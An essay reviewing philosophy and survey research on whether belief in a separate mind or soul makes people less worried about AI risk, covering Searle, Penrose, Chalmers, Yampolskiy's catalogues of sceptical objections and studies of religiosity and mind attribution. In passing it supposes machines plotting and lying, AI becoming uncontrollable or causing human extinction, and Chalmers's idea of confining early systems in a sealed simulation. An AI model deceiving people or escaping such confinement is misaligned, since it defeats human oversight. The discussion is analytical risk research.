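According to MIRI, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that AI would have to be conscious and have a will of its own to be evil, and that with spectacular luck we might have AI with the intentions of a lizard within thirty years. His main reason for telling people to relax seems to have been that machines capable of evil were centuries away. Someone who thinks the mind is purely physical, with no soul, could also expect it to take centuries to copy.

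### Philosophers who doubt machine minds without being dualists

Dualism and doubt about machine minds are different beliefs. The table sets out the views of four thinkers.

| | Is the human mind wholly physical? | Could a computer do everything a person does? | Could a computer be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descartes | No | No | No |
| Searle | Yes | In principle | Not just by running a program |
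| Penrose | Yes | No | No |
| Chalmers | No | Yes | Yes, if it is organised like a brain |

(Descartes wrote about machines in general, as there were no computers in 1637.)

Searle believed that the brain produces consciousness by physical processes, much as the stomach digests food. His most famous argument, from 1980, imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to send back excellent answers without understanding a word. Searle concluded that a computer can't understand anything merely by running a program. But he didn't think that only living brains could have minds. In a letter to The New York Review of Books answering a 1990 review, he denied believing that being made of transistors would prevent a computer from being conscious. He thought any conscious system would need the brain's power to cause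 consciousness.

The Chinese room is a poor argument for feeling safe. Its premise is that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If that premise holds, a machine could perform as well as a person without understanding anything, and people deceived by fraudulent letters from the room would lose as much money as if a person had written them.

Roger Penrose, a mathematician and physicist, believes there is a limit to what computers can do. His argument rests on a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Penrose says that a mathematician who understands the rules can see that this statement is true, so her understanding can't consist of following those rules. Since a computer only follows rules, he concludes that it can never fully match her.

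A common objection is that the mathematician can see this only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules as complicated as those a human brain might follow. Turing had already pointed out that people assert without proof that the human intellect has no such limits.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose also attributes awareness to physical processes in the brain, but he says that no computer can properly simulate them. He thinks the explanation lies in undiscovered physics. If he is right, ordinary computers have a permanent weakness, but it might never affect the skills needed to cause a disaster. Engineers who discovered the missing physics might also be able to build a machine that uses it.

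### A dualist who worries about superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers is the best-known living defender of a kind of dualism. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), he asks readers to imagine a "zombie", a creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way but has no experiences. He argues that because we can coherently imagine one, the physical facts alone don't explain consciousness.

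The zombie argument counts against the conclusion that AI is safe because machines cannot truly think. A zombie would do everything a person does, including plotting and lying, but would have no inner life. Chalmers holds that physical processes are enough to explain behaviour and that consciousness is something further. A dualist who agrees with him therefore has no reason to expect an unconscious machine to be less capable than a person.

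Chalmers told the New York Times in 2019 that intelligence is about what systems can do, while consciousness is more about subjective experience (quoted in Commonweal). In a 2010 paper on the "singularity", a supposed explosion of machine intelligence, he argued that superintelligent AI is likely to arrive eventually unless something prevents it. If machines produce what look like superintelligent results, he said, they will transform the world whether or not they are truly conscious or intelligent. He listed the end of the human race among the dangers, and discussed confining early systems to a simulated world from which nothing could leak out.

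Descartes and Chalmers disagree about the danger of machines because they disagree about what the non-physical part of a person does. Descartes believed the soul guides what people say and do, so people could tell that a machine without one was a machine. Chalmers believes the physical brain can guide speech and action by itself. Asking people only whether the mind is separate from the body would put both men in the same group.

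### How surveys of scepticism classify these objections

Sceptics of AI risk seem to use arguments about consciousness less than arguments about timing and control. Yampolskiy lists 35 objections, 13 of them technical, and "AI Can't be Conscious" is one of the technical ones. He says its supporters think AI has to be conscious to be dangerous, and he dismisses this because the case for AI risk doesn't assume that machines have experiences.

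The theological objection, that machines lack souls, has no entry of its own and appears only by name in a list of arguments that Turing had already answered. By contrast, at least three of the 35 objections are about timing, including the claim that superintelligence is too far away. Another three say that people will keep control because AI can be just a tool, or because they can turn it off or reprogram it. Yampolskiy calls the claim about distance "frequent" and the one about turning AI off "very common", but he uses neither term for the objection about consciousness.

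In 2023, Yampolskiy and Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher, published a much longer survey, *AI Risk Skepticism – A Comprehensive Survey*. It begins with arguments about time. Arguments about consciousness appear in a chapter on the belief that people will stay in control, alongside the claims that AI is only a tool and that humans are the real danger. This makes sense because people usually bring up consciousness to argue that a machine couldn't turn against anyone.

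Another chapter discusses "negative anthropocentricism", the two researchers' term for reserving certain qualities for human beings. One sceptical paper they cite lists curiosity, intuition, passion, wisdom and humour among the things only people can have. They reply that most safety researchers aren't worried about whether a deadly superintelligence would have a good sense of humour.

The survey also quotes a reply to Michael Shermer, who had argued that wiping out humanity would take aggression and that computers have no emotions. The reply was that, by the same reasoning, a heat-seeking missile could not steer towards its target, because it can't feel aggression either.

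Neither survey counts how many people hold each view, so both are weak evidence about what sceptics believe. An entry may be long only because the argument has many variations. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also sorted the objections by the kind of mistake they thought each one made, and a sceptic would probably have sorted them differently. Both surveys also draw on published arguments, which may differ from what people privately believe. A scientist who believes in the soul may prefer to write that superintelligence is centuries away, since colleagues are more likely to take that seriously.

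### Does belief in a special human mind explain complacency?

The idea that human pride makes people dismiss thinking machines is at least as old as Turing's paper. Turing wrote that we like to believe humans are superior to the rest of creation, and he thought this explained the popularity of the theological argument against thinking machines. He expected the feeling to be strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thought more than others do. He gave no evidence for these claims and may have been generalising from his colleagues.

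Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, makes a similar suggestion in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He says the threat to their sense of self-worth could be a significant reason why some people reject information about superintelligence. This explanation doesn't depend on belief in a soul either, since a chess master who believes the mind is purely physical could be just as unhappy about losing to a machine.

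Yampolskiy claims that people who are sceptical about other areas of science, such as evolution, are more likely to be sceptical about AI risk. If that were true, a belief that the human mind was specially created might explain both kinds of scepticism. But he supports the claim with a single web page from 2011 and gives no figures.

The charge of negative anthropocentricism rests on quotations from sceptics. The quotations show that some sceptics think only humans can have certain abilities, but not that this belief is why they are calm about AI. A person may first decide that AI isn't dangerous, perhaps because today's systems seem clumsy, and only later look for a reason why machines can never be like us.

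According to Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the writer Sam Harris expects superintelligence partly because he assumes that general intelligence comes only from physical matter. Dualists who reject that assumption could reasonably reject his conclusion. But they could also accept Chalmers's view that matter is enough for intelligence but not for consciousness, and then Harris's warning would apply to them too.

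The dualist argument is flawed, but it could still persuade people and make them complacent. Dualism might also make some people more afraid, because someone who believes that conscience comes from the soul could find a powerful machine without a soul especially frightening. None of these writers reports asking the same people both what they believe about the soul and how much they worry about AI.

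## Do people who believe in a separate mind or soul worry less about AI?

Nobody has shown that people who believe in a separate mind or soul worry less about AI. Most of the closest research was about religion instead. Where it found a link, more religious people tended to be more negative about AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if belief in the soul made people complacent.

Dualism, the belief that the mind is separate from the body, could explain widespread calm about AI only if many people held it. Many people do treat the two as separate in some situations, but researchers get very different answers depending on how they ask.

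### A perfect copy of a hamster

Forstmann and Burgmer (2015), in *Adults are intuitive mind-body dualists*, asked 98 people to imagine scientists putting a laboratory hamster named Jimmy into a machine that scans an object down to the last atom and builds an identical copy. Participants learned six physical facts about Jimmy, such as his limp, and six mental ones, such as his fear of a cruel intern. They then rated how far each fact applied to Jimmy and to the copy, from 1 ("definitely no") to 7 ("definitely yes").

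If minds are wholly physical, a perfect copy of Jimmy should fear the intern too. But participants gave the copy an average of 5.77 for physical traits and only 3.91 for mental ones. They rated Jimmy about the same on both, so they didn't think the machine had damaged his mind.

Forstmann and Burgmer conclude that most adults are still dualists at heart, whatever they have learned about the brain. The ratings are less decisive, because the middle of the scale, 4, meant "undecided", so participants as a group were unsure whether the copy would have Jimmy's mind. One of the mental traits was that Jimmy vividly remembers his sister, and a physicalist might say that the copy only seems to remember her, since he has never met her.

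Some of their seven other studies tested where these answers come from. People gave more dualist answers when they were doing another mental task at the same time, or when the researchers had encouraged them to think intuitively. This suggests that dualism is a first reaction, which people partly correct when they have time to think. People also gave less dualist answers when the machine rebuilt an animal from its original molecules instead of new ones, which is odd for a dualist, because a non-physical mind shouldn't depend on which molecules the body contains.

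People's stated opinions are less dualist than their reactions to the hamster. Forstmann and Burgmer cite research in which most Western adults denied that mind and body are entirely independent, and in which people leaned slightly towards physicalist statements. We don't know whether stated opinions or intuitive reactions matter more for worry about AI. People may rely on intuition when they answer a pollster in five seconds, and on their considered views once they have read a book about superintelligence.

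### Thoughts after death

In the hamster task, people may doubt that a machine could copy anything as delicate as a thought, whether or not they are dualists. To address this, Iris Berent, a psychologist at Northeastern University, added a second question. In the Cognitive Science Society's *How to tell a dualist?*, she describes asking people which of a person's traits would appear in a replica of that person's body and which would persist after death. People who only consider thoughts fragile should expect them to be missing in both cases, whereas dualists should expect them to be missing from the replica but to survive death.

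Berent found that people judged thoughts less likely than traits such as seeing or anger to appear in the replica, but no less likely to persist in the afterlife, which fits the dualist pattern. However, they expected innate knowledge to survive death better than learned knowledge, such as the difference between Paris and London. Berent thinks this comes from a competing belief that every living thing has an inborn essence in its body. She therefore describes dualism as a soft bias that other beliefs can outweigh.

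Berent and Rachel Theodore also compared autistic people with others, according to Northeastern University's *Research shows idea that mind and body are separate is natural*. Autistic participants were more likely to expect thoughts to appear in the replica, and they did not expect thoughts to persist after death. Berent attributes dualism to "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think and feel, which autistic people tend to find harder. If she is right, dualism may be hard to remove with science lessons, because most people use this ability in every conversation. But the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how religious they were, which could also explain the results.

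### Is dualism the default?

Evidence from a wider range of cultures suggests that dualism isn't most people's starting point. In *Intuitive dualism and afterlife beliefs*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues asked people in six populations, including non-Western societies, what continues after death. As in earlier research, people thought that knowledge and desires were more likely to continue than bodily states. But in every culture, most people gave mostly non-dualist answers. Barrett and colleagues argue that people's default is "intuitive materialism", the assumption that the mind stops when the body dies.

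These findings can coexist. Suppose 30% of people say a dead man still knows his wife's name and 10% say he still feels hungry. Psychologists who compare the two kinds of trait will find signs of dualism, even though dualists are a minority, since 70% of people said he no longer knows her name.

*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a more direct survey, in which people answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion, including whether each consists of something physical and whether the physical parts are enough to produce it. People generally treated digestion as physical, but their answers about consciousness were mixed. Those who believed more strongly in an immortal soul gave less physicalist answers. Physicalist and dualist views of consciousness both seem common, so if dualism affects how people see AI, enough people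 hold it to influence public opinion.

### Does science education weaken dualism?

There is little evidence on whether science lessons make people less dualist. Forstmann and Burgmer say that children seem to acquire physicalism as they grow up, through education and the surrounding culture. Young children think that people need a brain to remember facts or do sums, but not to love their brothers and sisters. Older children and adults differ from them in age and experience as well as schooling, so comparing the groups doesn't show what the lessons contribute. Forstmann and Burgmer also cite research in which people kept their earlier intuitions alongside scientific knowledge.

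People may also reinterpret what they learn to fit a belief that the mind and brain are separate things that affect each other. Valtonen, Ahn and Cimpian (2021) suggest in *Neurodualism* that when people with this belief learn that the brain is the physical basis of the mind, they conclude that the brain must have the stronger influence. In one of the paper's five studies, people said more often that a change in a person's brain comes with a change in the mind than the reverse. In another, people imagined scientists altering 25% of someone's brain, and expected this to change the mind more than altering 25% of the mind would change the brain.

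A physicalist should expect the reverse. If the mind is something the brain does, every change in the mind involves a change in the brain, but a small change in the brain may not change the mind. The participants had apparently learned that the brain is important but still believed the mind is something else.

Practising psychotherapists showed the same pattern, but only "to some extent". Their training may have weakened it, or people with a different view of the mind may be more likely to become therapists.

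A neurodualist, who thinks the brain strongly influences thought, could view AI quite differently from Descartes. They have less reason to rule out an intelligent machine than someone who attributes thought entirely to the soul. Science education might therefore change how dualists think about AI even if it doesn't make them less dualist.

### Dismissal or resentment

Dualists might dismiss AI as mere machinery. The argument that AI is safe because it has no soul is flawed, but they could still find it reassuring.

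Many people doubt that AI could have an inner life. According to *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025), 44% of participants in a study by Ladak and Caviola believed AI could never have feelings, 31% were unsure and 25% thought it might. In a separate survey, only 24% said AI could never be sentient (able to have experiences such as pleasure and pain). Some of these people may be dualists, but others may think feelings require living cells. According to the same paper, it is very plausible that attitudes will change, perhaps quickly, once people deal with more humanlike AI.

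Dualists might instead resent AI. *Aversion against machines with complex mental abilities* (Grundke, Appel and Stein, 2024) describes a theory that sophisticated machines disturb people because they challenge humanity's position as the "pride of creation". On this theory, such machines would most threaten people who believe that God gave humans a unique place in the world, and a dualist would be more uneasy than a physicalist about a machine that appears to think.

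Dualism might even make it easier to believe in thinking machines, because people who think of minds as separable from brains can imagine a mind in almost anything. Forstmann and Burgmer point out that a talking shoe in an advertisement doesn't confuse anyone, although shoes have no brain. People can also believe in souls without reserving them for humans. Grundke and colleagues add that cultures influenced by Buddhism and Shintoism may be more comfortable with humanlike machines, or even with the idea that a machine has its own spirit.

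One person can also fit both predictions. A churchgoer might find a robot with a human face repulsive but dismiss the idea that it could take over the world. She would seem worried in a study of robots but not in a poll about extinction.

### Religious people's attitudes to AI

*God or the Machine?* (2026) reports two surveys in which people who were more religious had more negative attitudes to AI. The first measured anxiety about AI in a nationally representative sample of 1,021 people in Chile. In the second, 411 religious Americans said whether they saw AI as a threat. The second survey also tested three possible reasons for the link: moral progressivism, belief that God made humans in his image, and dislike of "playing God".

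The findings suggest that social identity and moral objections to interfering with nature may influence attitudes to AI, though neither has much to do with whether machines can think. A Catholic who objects to genetic engineering because it interferes with God's work could object to AI for the same reason, even if she thinks chatbots are stupid. The American survey also included only religious people, so it compared the devout with the less devout and can't show how either group differs from atheists.

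Grundke and colleagues came closer to testing the theory about human uniqueness. They ran two experiments, the first with 391 German speakers and the second with 617 Americans. Half the participants read that a robot called Ellix could think and feel, and the other half read that it was a simple tool. All of them then rated from 1 to 7 how uneasy, unnerved and creeped out they felt.

| | Tool robot | Robot with a mind | Change in unease with higher religiosity |
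|---|---|---|---|
| German speakers | 1.91 | 3.38 | +0.28 |
| Americans | 2.40 | 3.78 | +0.06 (could easily be chance) |

The last column shows the difference in unease for each standard deviation of religiosity. More religious German speakers were slightly more uneasy about both robots, but religion made no clear difference among the Americans. That is a little surprising, because the researchers chose an American sample partly to include more religious people.

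If religious people resented machines for encroaching on what makes humans special, religion should have mattered more for the robot with a mind than for the tool. But it barely changed the gap between the two robots in either experiment. The results don't rule out an effect of up to about a third of a point, though, and both samples had low average religiosity (2.03 and 2.87 out of 7). The experiments also measured whether people found Ellix creepy, not whether they thought AI might kill them.

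Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, surveyed 159 Americans about the singularity, a topic nearer to extinction. They defined it as the point when AI surpasses human intelligence and starts to improve itself. More religious people expected worse consequences from it (a correlation of 0.21), but they were not clearly more afraid of it. The correlation between religiosity and fear was 0.15, and with so few participants the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.3.

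The statements about fear included worry that AI would become uncontrollable, while those about consequences partly covered ordinary problems, such as whether the singularity would increase loneliness. So religion was more clearly linked to the outcomes that had less to do with losing control. Of the participants, 45% were not religious at all.

In other research, religious people appear less hostile to AI. Fel and Kozak (2025) found that Christians had moderate emotions about AI, slightly more positive than negative. Non-believers had the widest range of emotions and the most intense ones. If non-believers include both the most enthusiastic and the most frightened people, their average could be close to that of Christians even though individual non-believers feel very differently.

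*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) cites the popularity of religious chatbots as a sign that openness and resistance to AI may coexist among religious people. Someone might ask a chatbot to explain a Bible passage and still object to AI making moral decisions.

### Why religion is a poor substitute for dualism

Even a strong link between religion and worry about AI would be weak evidence about dualism, because many people are religious or dualist but not both. An atheist may believe that consciousness is non-physical, as Chalmers argues without appealing to God. Some Christians don't believe in a soul that can live without a body, and expect God to raise the dead bodily.

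Religious people also tend to have more in common than their beliefs about the mind. They may belong to a congregation, follow its leaders' opinions, or live where few people work with computers. Any of these could affect how they feel about AI.

Measures of religiosity also vary. One statement Grundke and colleagues used was that God has given humanity a complete guide to happiness and salvation, which people must follow completely. This statement identifies people with strict religious beliefs, so a liberal Christian who firmly believes in the soul might disagree with it and receive a low score.

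Belief in an immortal soul would be a better substitute, because people who hold it tend to have less physicalist views of consciousness. But a survey would also need to ask what people think the soul or non-physical mind does, since Descartes and Chalmers disagree about that.

### How seeing a mind in AI affects worry

If dualists are calm because they think machines have no minds, persuading people that a machine has a mind should make them more worried. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) tested this in four experiments with 2,702 people, who read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion.

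In the first experiment, half of the participants read that Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and the other half read that it couldn't. In the second, half read that it had sensations and moods, and the other half read that it had none. Everyone then rated how strongly they agreed that AI in general may harm them, other Americans and future generations. Describing Corion as autonomous raised average agreement by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and so did describing it as sentient.

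In the four experiments combined, autonomy increased people's sense of threat more than sentience did, and the effect of sentience was inconsistent. That counts somewhat against the idea that denying machines an inner life would make people calm. A dualist who believes a machine has no soul can still accept that it acts by itself, as a self-driving car does.

However, people seem to connect the two qualities. In the second experiment, reading about Corion's sensations and moods also raised people's ratings of its autonomy by 37 points on a scale from 0 to 100. If the connection works in reverse, a dualist who is sure that a machine feels nothing may also assume that it can't act independently. Dualism could then reassure people through this intuition, even though they never state it as an argument.

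Survey data from the Sentience Institute, a research organisation where several of these researchers work, seem to contradict the experiments. *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) surveyed 1,099 American adults. Those who attributed more mind to language models saw AI as less of a threat and less of a risk to humanity's existence. If people were calm about AI because they thought it mindless, those who attributed more mind to it should have seen more danger.

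The contradiction may come from how the survey measured mind. The score averaged 14 abilities, including four about values and behavior: understanding human values, upholding them, keeping goals that are safe for humans, and being friendly. People who think ChatGPT is kind and helpful would get a high score and also see less danger in it. A score based only on feelings, or a question about whether machines could ever be sentient, would better test the claim about dualists.

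The institute's other figures for 2023 show that people can fear AI without thinking it is sentient. In *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) report that 18.8% of Americans thought some existing AI was sentient, but 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Many of those who expected extinction therefore didn't think any existing AI was sentient, though some of them may have expected future AI to be.

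People also rated AI's ability to think analytically higher than its ability to have feelings, with averages of 67 and 37 on a scale from 0 to 100. Evidently, people can deny that AI has feelings and still believe that it can reason. For most warnings about losing control of AI, its ability to reason matters more than whether it has feelings.

The same survey project found that 69% of Americans supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI that is smarter than humans. Support for banning sentient AI could mean that people resent rivals to the human mind, but some may have wanted to prevent AI from suffering.

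### From science education to fear of extinction

If science education weakens dualism, and dualism makes people complacent about AI, then science education would make people more worried about AI. A proper test would have to measure science education, dualism and concern about extinction in the same people. No published study appears to have done this, although a limited search could easily have missed one.

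Coelho and colleagues came fairly close to testing this, because they asked the same people about their schooling, religion and fear of the singularity. Level of education was unrelated to fear (a correlation of −0.04) and to expecting bad consequences (−0.09). But they measured years of schooling instead of science education, and religion instead of dualism.

Suppose, for illustration, that one standard deviation more science education makes people 0.2 standard deviations less dualist, and that one standard deviation more dualism makes them 0.2 standard deviations less concerned about extinction. Then one standard deviation more science education would, by reducing dualism, make people 0.04 standard deviations (0.2 × 0.2) more concerned.

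| Effect of education on dualism | Effect of dualism on concern | Effect of education on concern, through dualism |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.04 |
| −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.04 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 |

In the first row, education makes people slightly more concerned. If half the population were initially concerned about extinction, one standard deviation more science education would raise the share to about 51.6%. In the second row, dualists are more worried than other people, perhaps because they resent machines that seem to think, so education reduces concern by the same amount. The effect is large only if both links are strong, as in the last row.

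A researcher would need about 4,900 people, roughly the size of Pew's American surveys, to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.04. But even Pew couldn't find this effect by comparing educated people with everyone else, because education also affects concern in other ways. If graduates see more benefits in AI and this lowers their concern by 0.10, the overall effect of education would be −0.06. A pollster would find that educated people worry slightly less, and couldn't tell from this that the loss of dualist beliefs had raised their concern by 0.04.

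Testing each link separately is much easier, because about 200 people give the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. A survey of a few hundred people with a science quiz and questions about the soul and extinction could show whether both links exist and whether each is positive or negative. It should also measure unease with humanlike machines, since dualism might increase that unease but reduce fear of extinction.

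Such a survey would still leave cause and effect uncertain. An experiment could help by teaching a random half of the participants how the brain produces thoughts and feelings. But if Valtonen and colleagues are right, some of those taught would probably come away believing that the brain controls the mind and that the two are still separate.
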